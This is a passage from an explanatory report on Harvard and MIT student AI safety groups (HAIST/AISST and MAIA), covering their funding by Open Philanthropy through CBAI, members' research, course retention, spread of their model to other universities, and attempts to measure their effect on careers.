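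AISST also runs weekend workshops with MAIA in Essex, Massachusetts. *Workshops and Events Lead*, a 2026 job advert from the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, describes five workshops a year, with a plan to increase to eight workshops. Each has about 40 participants and ten guests from AI companies, research groups and universities. Past participants have built a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots, from scratch. *News*, from CAIAC, a student AI safety group at Columbia, lists the speakers at the April 2025 workshop, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab. The Anthropic speaker, Samuel Marks, was an AISST member.

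Within Harvard, the group has worked with the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. Together they ran a series of talks on AI governance in autumn 2024 and another in spring 2025, according to the centre's *Student Leaders In AI*. Its student handout, *Get Involved @ BKC* (2025), lists AISST alongside the centre's own labs and projects. Lawfare's author biography *Lam Tran* describes a Georgetown graduate student as a former "AISST Fellow" at the centre and at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a joint placement in summer 2025.

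### Who pays for it?

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) is the nonprofit behind both student groups. Davies, Levin, Kuhan Jeyapragasan and a fourth organiser formed it in late 2022. Jeyapragasan had previously organised at Stanford. The founders argued that students could quickly start doing useful safety work, and that the Boston area needed more offices, research opportunities, advanced training and events to help them. By its first announcement, CBAI was already planning a winter machine learning bootcamp and hiring full-time staff.

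Manifund's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*, a profile on a charity funding site, describes the initiative (CBAI) as the "fiscal sponsor" of the Harvard and MIT teams. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives and manages money for a project that lacks charitable status of its own. CBAI also gives the teams administrative support, which provides some continuity when their student leaders graduate.

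Almost all of the AI safety team's known funding comes from Open Philanthropy, as does Harvard Effective Altruism's. The grants to both groups appear on the websites of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. The dates of two grants come from Longterm Wiki, a third-party database, in its entry *Centre for Effective Altruism — Harvard AI Safety Office* and its entry on CBAI.

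| Group | Date | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | August 2022 | $250,000 | Temporary office for one year | Open Philanthropy |
| Harvard | After February 2023 | $151,678 | Office lease | Open Philanthropy |
| Harvard | November 2023 | $550,000 | Education and outreach | Good Ventures |
| MIT | Not given | $143,751 | Office rent | Open Philanthropy |
| MIT | December 2023 | $612,470 | Operating costs and office | Good Ventures |
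| Both | March 2023 | $387,741 | CBAI's outreach and education, including both groups | Open Philanthropy |
| Both | October 2024 | $1,170,000 | Operating costs | Good Ventures |

These grants total about $3.3 million, including roughly $950,000 for Harvard alone and $760,000 for MIT alone. The first Harvard grant went to the Centre for Effective Altruism, and CBAI received all the others. The total excludes $284,629 from January 2023. Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative — Machine Learning Bootcamps* records that this money paid for bootcamps in Berkeley and Cambridge and a student research programme at Harvard and MIT.

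It also leaves out a much larger grant that is easy to confuse with HAIST's. In August 2022, Open Philanthropy committed $8,875,000 over five years to a different Harvard Square office for around 50 people working at EA organisations and related projects, according to Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — Harvard Square Coworking Space*.

This is a lot of money for student groups. If HAIST's November 2023 grant lasted until the joint grant eleven months later, it came to about $9,000 for each of the 60 or so members, although the fellows benefited too. Whether that is good value depends on how many recruits would not have entered the field otherwise, as with the retreats that Levin defended.

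CBAI now does more than support students. It spent about $1.1 million in each of 2023 and 2024, according to tax data compiled by Grantable. It also received a further $350,000 from Open Philanthropy for its own summer research fellowship, according to Good Ventures, and wrote in a 2026 job advert that it plans to quadruple its staff. MAIA still names Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as its funder. The student groups therefore depend heavily on one donor and one intermediary, and would probably have to shrink considerably if either stopped supporting them.

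### What have members produced?

In autumn 2024, AISST (2024) published a list of more than 24 papers and policy works its members had released since June 1. Some of the undergraduate work is impressive. Rowan Wang contributed to "circuit breakers", a method that interrupts a language model when its internal activity starts to look harmful. Oam Patel worked on a study showing that chatbots form an internal picture of the user's age, gender, education and social class. When the researchers changed that picture to show a poorer user, the chatbot became more likely to recommend cheap flights. Carson Ezell was a first author of a paper arguing that outside auditors cannot properly judge an AI system if they can only give it inputs and look at the outputs.

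But the list is better evidence of who belonged to AISST than of what the group did. Three members who already had research careers appear on 12 of the roughly 25 works it describes. Marks had been a postdoctoral researcher at Northeastern before joining Anthropic, Claudio Mayrink Verdun was a postdoc at Harvard, and Ekdeep Singh Lubana had done a doctorate at the University of Michigan. Three of Verdun's papers are about MRI scans and have little to do with catastrophic risks from AI. Members had also spent the summer in San Francisco, London, Washington and elsewhere, often working with outside researchers who deserve much of the credit.

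The list also includes a survey of 326 Harvard undergraduates by Wu and Jurkovic, then AISST's director and deputy director. About 40% agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and a similar share expected AI to surpass humans in almost all respects within 30 years. Students who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer, which would inflate these figures. The survey also doesn't show whether AISST influenced these views, because there was no earlier survey to compare it with and students hear about AI from many other places.

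Several early organisers and members now work in the field. Jurkovic interned at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, and was working there by August 2025. CAIAC's speaker list for an event that month gives Jeyapragasan's affiliation as CBAI and that of Nadeau, a former deputy director of HAIST, as Open Philanthropy, the group's main funder. Open Philanthropy's continued support is therefore not an entirely independent endorsement of HAIST. This is not evidence of favouritism, because the first grants came while Nadeau was still a student and the public grant notices do not list who recommended them.

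None of this shows how much difference the group made. HAIST began with people who were already considering careers in alignment, and AISST now selects people for its fellowships and again for membership. Many members would probably have found internships, supervisors and jobs without it, particularly as public interest in AI grew rapidly after 2022. Harvard also has more routes into the field now. Wu complained in 2024 that no Harvard class treated the subject as AISST did, but the computer scientist Boaz Barak now teaches *CS 2881 AI Safety*, which ran in autumn 2025 and again in 2026.

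AISST could get a much better idea of whether its fellowships change careers by tracking the applicants who narrowly missed a place and comparing them with those who narrowly got one. It rejects around 50 applicants per fellowship each semester, so it could build a useful sample within a few years.

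## Did HAIST and MAIA become the model for other universities, and does the model work?

At the start of autumn 2022, HAIST and its sister group at MIT, MAIA, were about 15 students from both universities who read papers together once a week. Three months later they were two large organisations with an introductory course, an office and a research programme. Students elsewhere have since copied parts of this, sometimes almost word for word. But the basic format is older than HAIST, and there is no good evidence yet on how many careers it changes.

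### One term in 2022

The organisers published their figures at the end of that term in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*. Over 230 people applied to the introductory course. About 130 enrolled, in 13 weekly groups, and about 60 were still attending when the organisers wrote. Another 20 students joined a research programme, and 85 people, including outside guests, came to at least one of two retreats.

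That is a retention rate of about 46% across two campuses with quite different results. *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups*, which the organisers wrote for other universities, puts drop-out from HAIST's groups at around 40%. If each campus enrolled half the students, MIT kept about a third. The rate also doesn't show why people quit or what those who stayed did next. It would count students who came every week for the free dinner as retained, but not those who left early to do safety research.

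The two small groups on AI governance kept 14 of their 15 participants. A Stanford organiser who commented on the report suspected that most of them were already interested in the subject.

### What they built, and why

The course was adapted from AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF), a reading list that the AI governance researcher Richard Ngo created in January 2021. In the original, participants did about two and a half hours of reading and exercises at home, then met for an hour and a half. Sam Marks, who organised HAIST and MAIA's version, lengthened the meetings to two hours and had participants do all the reading during them, as in HAIST's Monday meetings. Slow readers took about one and a half times as long as fast ones, so the organisers printed extra texts for people who finished early.

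Marks and Davies compared this with an AGISF group that HAIST had run in spring 2022 with reading at home. They thought people in the new format understood the texts better, had livelier discussions and stayed more alert. This is only their impression, and the students and much else had also changed between the two terms. The new format also covered less. It took about two hours a week, while a conscientious participant in the original spent about four. Covering less is probably worthwhile if most students don't do the homework.

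The organisers were unusually careful about the readings. They tested them on the groups that met early in the week and, if a text got a poor response, tried to replace it before the later groups met. They sometimes deliberately gave groups different texts.

All but one of the facilitators had done research on the topic they taught, and most were PhD students. The organisers thought this improved the discussions and made the course more credible. They valued the Harvard office because newcomers often met experienced members there and the organisers no longer had to look for rooms. The retreats let the keenest students meet people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Several participants at each retreat said they were now much more likely to pursue a career in AI safety, but the report includes no exact number and no information on whether they did.

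More than a dozen organisers spent over ten hours a week on the groups, and several worked on them nearly full time.

### What went wrong

The organisers weren't sure why so many students dropped out at MIT. They suspected the late start, the lack of an office, fewer friends joining together and a dislike of reading groups at MIT.

They had also left the recent work on interpretability, which many students liked most, until the seventh and eighth weeks, when many others had already left. Experienced members got too little attention, especially at MIT, where advanced meetings started late in the term. The research programme began only in late October, so most of its students did little research. One organiser guessed that it had six to ten projects, with one to three students on each, and that almost none of the students had done research before. That organiser thought the programme was valuable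 mostly for teaching skills, and had told applicants that some of the projects probably wouldn't help with alignment.

MAIA has since fixed much of this. It has an office open to members day and night, weekly research discussions, and technical training with paid teaching assistants. According to MIT AI Alignment, the introductory course in autumn 2026 lasts eight weeks and still has no homework. Each group has about ten students, as in 2022, but now has two facilitators. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) sets out the spring version, which covered the basics of machine learning, then trends in AI, then alignment. MIT AI Alignment counts more than 300 active members and 43 papers by members and alumni. Those figures show that the group is large and busy, but not whether fewer students now drop out.

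### What can a smaller group copy?

A group at the University of Southern California had no PhD students to act as mentors. An organiser who had just helped start it asked, in a comment on the 2022 report, whether its members should lead research projects themselves or concentrate on learning skills.

One of the HAIST and MAIA organisers replied that an hour a week from a mentor is enough, but that a group without mentors should teach machine learning instead. Students get little out of projects they invent themselves, and a frustrating project could put them off AI safety altogether. The report also advised smaller groups to make one or two programmes excellent before adding more.

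They also discussed what to teach first. USC had combined AGISF with a more technical course, and its students seemed to prefer the technical part, especially the coding. But many remained unconvinced that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The HAIST and MAIA organiser said any course on AI attracts people who are excited about AI and don't care much about safety. AGISF covers safety in its first weeks, so these people can leave before anyone spends time teaching them technical skills.

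This is hard to reconcile with the report's plan to teach the technical material earlier. If the early weeks are partly meant to filter people out, some of the drop-out is intentional, and a course that kept everyone might train more people to build dangerous systems. The organisers had no data on who left, so they couldn't tell whether those students were indifferent or bored.

### Who copied whom?

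*Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* suggested that other groups might succeed in the same way as HAIST. The clearest case of copying is at Berkeley, where the student AI safety group, BASIS, says it adopted its policy curriculum from Harvard's group, AISST, and added to it. The four main items in the curriculum's first full week are the same as those in AISST's syllabus, including the instruction to watch the first 12.5 minutes of a video.

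Columbia probably followed Harvard's model. CAIAC's *Technical Fellowship* describes a two-hour weekly meeting with a meal, no outside work and facilitators with research experience. Its sentence about past fellows is almost identical to one from AISST, with "Columbia" in place of "Harvard". But CAIAC doesn't name a source, and the match alone can't prove who wrote the sentence first.

Georgia Tech's group borrowed less from AISST and MAIA. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, two of its organisers, Yixiong and Parv, call AISST and MAIA the best at building a brand, but say they distilled Georgia Tech's syllabus from a course by BlueDot Impact, which runs the successor to AGISF. Northwestern's *Spring 2025 AI Safety Fellowship* met for only an hour, which leaves little time for reading during the meeting.

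Many organisers have come to agree with HAIST that students should do the reading during the session. When about 15 organisers voted on such questions at a workshop, nine favoured this and two disagreed, although many groups, perhaps most, still set homework. But nearly all who voted on advertising thought a group's should mention catastrophic risk, which HAIST's founders had played down in its early days.

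HAIST cannot have started the movement, because other universities were already running the same course. *AI safety university groups*, a 2022 guide for new organisers, lists nine that ran the course, AGISF, that spring: Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford, Georgia Tech, Virginia, Northwestern, MIT, Harvard and the Montreal institute Mila. The guide compares the course to the introductory EA programme, which about 50 student groups had already used to get started. The weekly discussion group came from effective altruism, and most of the early syllabus came from Ngo.

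Ideas also moved in both directions between Harvard and Stanford. Stanford's EA group based its first introductory fellowship on Harvard EA's syllabus. Jeyapragasan later came from Stanford to help run HAIST and MAIA. After reading the two groups' 2022 report, a Stanford organiser promised to replicate some of their success at Stanford.

The Harvard and MIT groups did have a more direct channel to other universities through CBAI, which supports both. CBAI received three grants, totalling about $183,000, for multi-day workshops for organisers of university AI groups. Open Philanthropy gave $38,220 in August 2023, $66,950 that December, and $78,000 in a third grant, listed in its *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative AI Research and Governance Workshop 2024* (2024). The grants gave CBAI a chance to spread its methods, but how far it succeeded is unclear because the grant notices don't list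 who came or what they learned.

Since then, Kairos, a national nonprofit founded in mid-2024, has largely taken over that role. It took on a mentoring programme for organisers that the Centre for Effective Altruism had created, and in July 2025 it also took over Open Philanthropy's funding of AI safety organisers (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025, *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*). According to Kairos (2026), the combined programme has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given Kairos $50 million for two years. New organisers are now more likely to learn the job from a Kairos mentor than from Harvard, although the mentor may well pass on habits that started at Harvard.

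Copying also has drawbacks. A former organiser at Oxford regretted continuing the previous year's plan with little thought, assuming that smarter people had already worked it out. The group ran many things adequately but few well. It had also recruited students who loved research, hardly any of whom wanted to run a club.

### How many groups are there now?

The 2022 guide counted 16 university groups with substantial AI safety activities, including EA clubs, and about 30 by that November. Organisers later counted around 70 AI safety groups worldwide. Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, found groups at 37 of the top 100 American universities. They call MAIA, AISST and BASIS some of the field's strongest sources of talent, but they run a project to start more groups, so they have an interest in saying so.

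Their list of universities without a group includes USC, where the organiser who questioned HAIST had founded one in 2022, and New York University, whose EA club was among the original 16. Both efforts seem to have lapsed, probably because students graduate. CBAI gives HAIST and MAIA a continuity that most groups lack, and this may be the hardest part of the model to copy.

### Does it change careers?

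HAIST surveyed participants before and after its course on how far they were considering a career in AI safety. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rose from 4.7 to 7.4. But only about 45% of people answered the first survey and 65% the second, and around 40% dropped out in between. The organisers acknowledged that part of the rise probably reflected who had stayed in the course.

It could even account for the whole increase. If the 65% refers to those who stayed, the final average covers about 39% of the people who started. If those people had been at 7.4 all along and everyone else had started at around 3, the first average would still have been 4.7, and the course would have changed nobody's mind. That assumption is extreme, and the course probably had some effect, but the survey can't show how much.

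In 2024, organisers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) asked students in their technical course whether they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Twenty-two answered after the first session and 16 after the last. Lucy and Josh report in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* that the answers barely changed, which surprised Josh, who had expected good arguments about the risk to redirect many students. The samples are tiny, and asking whether students "intend" to pursue such a career is a stricter test than asking whether they would "consider" it. Still, drop-out should have raised UBC's figures as well as HAIST's, so the small change at UBC is a reason to doubt that persuasion caused most of HAIST's large one. UBC's founders know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety, and guess that the group influenced some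 of them.

The best recent results come from the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative, which reports that more than 15 members got paid fellowships or full-time jobs in AI safety in 2025–26, at places including METR, Anthropic and Meta. It calls this an outlier year. The group had accepted over 150 people into its courses, but some of those placed may have joined earlier, so the two numbers don't give a reliable placement rate.

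Georgia Tech's technical groups kept about 50% of their members and its policy groups kept 85%. HAIST and MAIA had similar retention in 2022, even though Georgia Tech assigned the reading as homework. Many Georgia Tech students didn't do it, and the organisers are now considering having them read during meetings. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that HAIST's format of reading during meetings improves the quality of discussion more than attendance.

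The organisers give much of the credit to one-to-one conversations, as Harvard's EA organisers did in 2018. One student joined the team within a week of having dinner with an organiser and is now chief of staff at METR. But the organisers also say that almost everyone likely to stay in the field was interested early on. This suggests that the group does more to find keen people and speed their progress than to persuade indifferent ones.

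Their attempts to give everyone else a next step mostly failed. Only two of six student research projects are likely to produce something publishable. Of the roughly 40 people who joined machine learning self-study groups, two still work with the club. The HAIST and MAIA organiser's 2022 warning about poorly mentored research looks right, but the suggested alternative, teaching technical skills, didn't work either when students were left mostly to themselves.

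Kairos used an AI agent to search for past participants in its programmes, checked the matches by hand and found around 80 in full-time jobs at AI safety organisations. It believes it caused a large share of these moves, partly because many of the people had been through no other programme, but they might have entered the field without Kairos. The 80 also include people from SPAR, a research mentoring programme that recently drew 6,000 applications in one round, so many people were already trying to enter the field.

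### What is a student group worth?

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* put a price on an imaginary group resembling HAIST, MAIA or Stanford's. The model measures benefit in research years, adjusted for quality. One unit is a year's work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. For each participant, the model calculates:

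research years = researcher type × ability × ∫ (hours × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

The benefit is the integral over a 60-year career with the programme minus the same integral without it. In the simplest example, ten undergraduates each have a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years, which gives 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 research years. All 11.6 count as benefit because the example assumes that, without the programme, the students would have done research with no bearing on safety.

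The model's hypothetical student group costs $350,000 and produces 50 research years, or about 140 per million dollars. Undergraduate research stipends produce 340 per million dollars, and directly funding a research scientist of ten times average ability produces 170. But the group's total is 170 research years before adjusting for ability and relevance, 980 after that adjustment, and 50 after also discounting later work by 20% a year and accounting for people who are less productive or leave the field.

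The result therefore depends mostly on how far a group moves people towards more useful research, which nobody has measured. The Center for AI Safety called its inputs first-pass guesses and acknowledged that two plausible views about relevance could give results that differ by a factor of a thousand. The result also depends on how heavily the model discounts participants' work. Kairos now thinks its most promising participants start doing useful work within five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it once expected. If that is right, the model's discount is too heavy.

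A controlled comparison would replace the biggest of these guesses with evidence. Groups could set a minimum standard for applicants and choose at random among those who meet it. They might lose little by this, since Yale's organisers found that interview scores didn't predict who became involved. Someone would then have to follow everyone for several years, including those who weren't chosen and those who dropped out, and record who ended up working on AI safety and what they did.

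No single campus is big enough for a lottery trial. If 5% of the applicants who lost the lottery later worked in the field, and 10% of those who won, the trial would need roughly 430 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Georgia Tech received about 360 applications in 2025–26. Kairos works with enough groups to pool their applicants, and could also randomly assign some sections to do the reading during meetings and others at home. Many applicants who lost would take an online course instead, so the trial would measure how much a campus group adds beyond the alternatives, which is what a funder needs to know.
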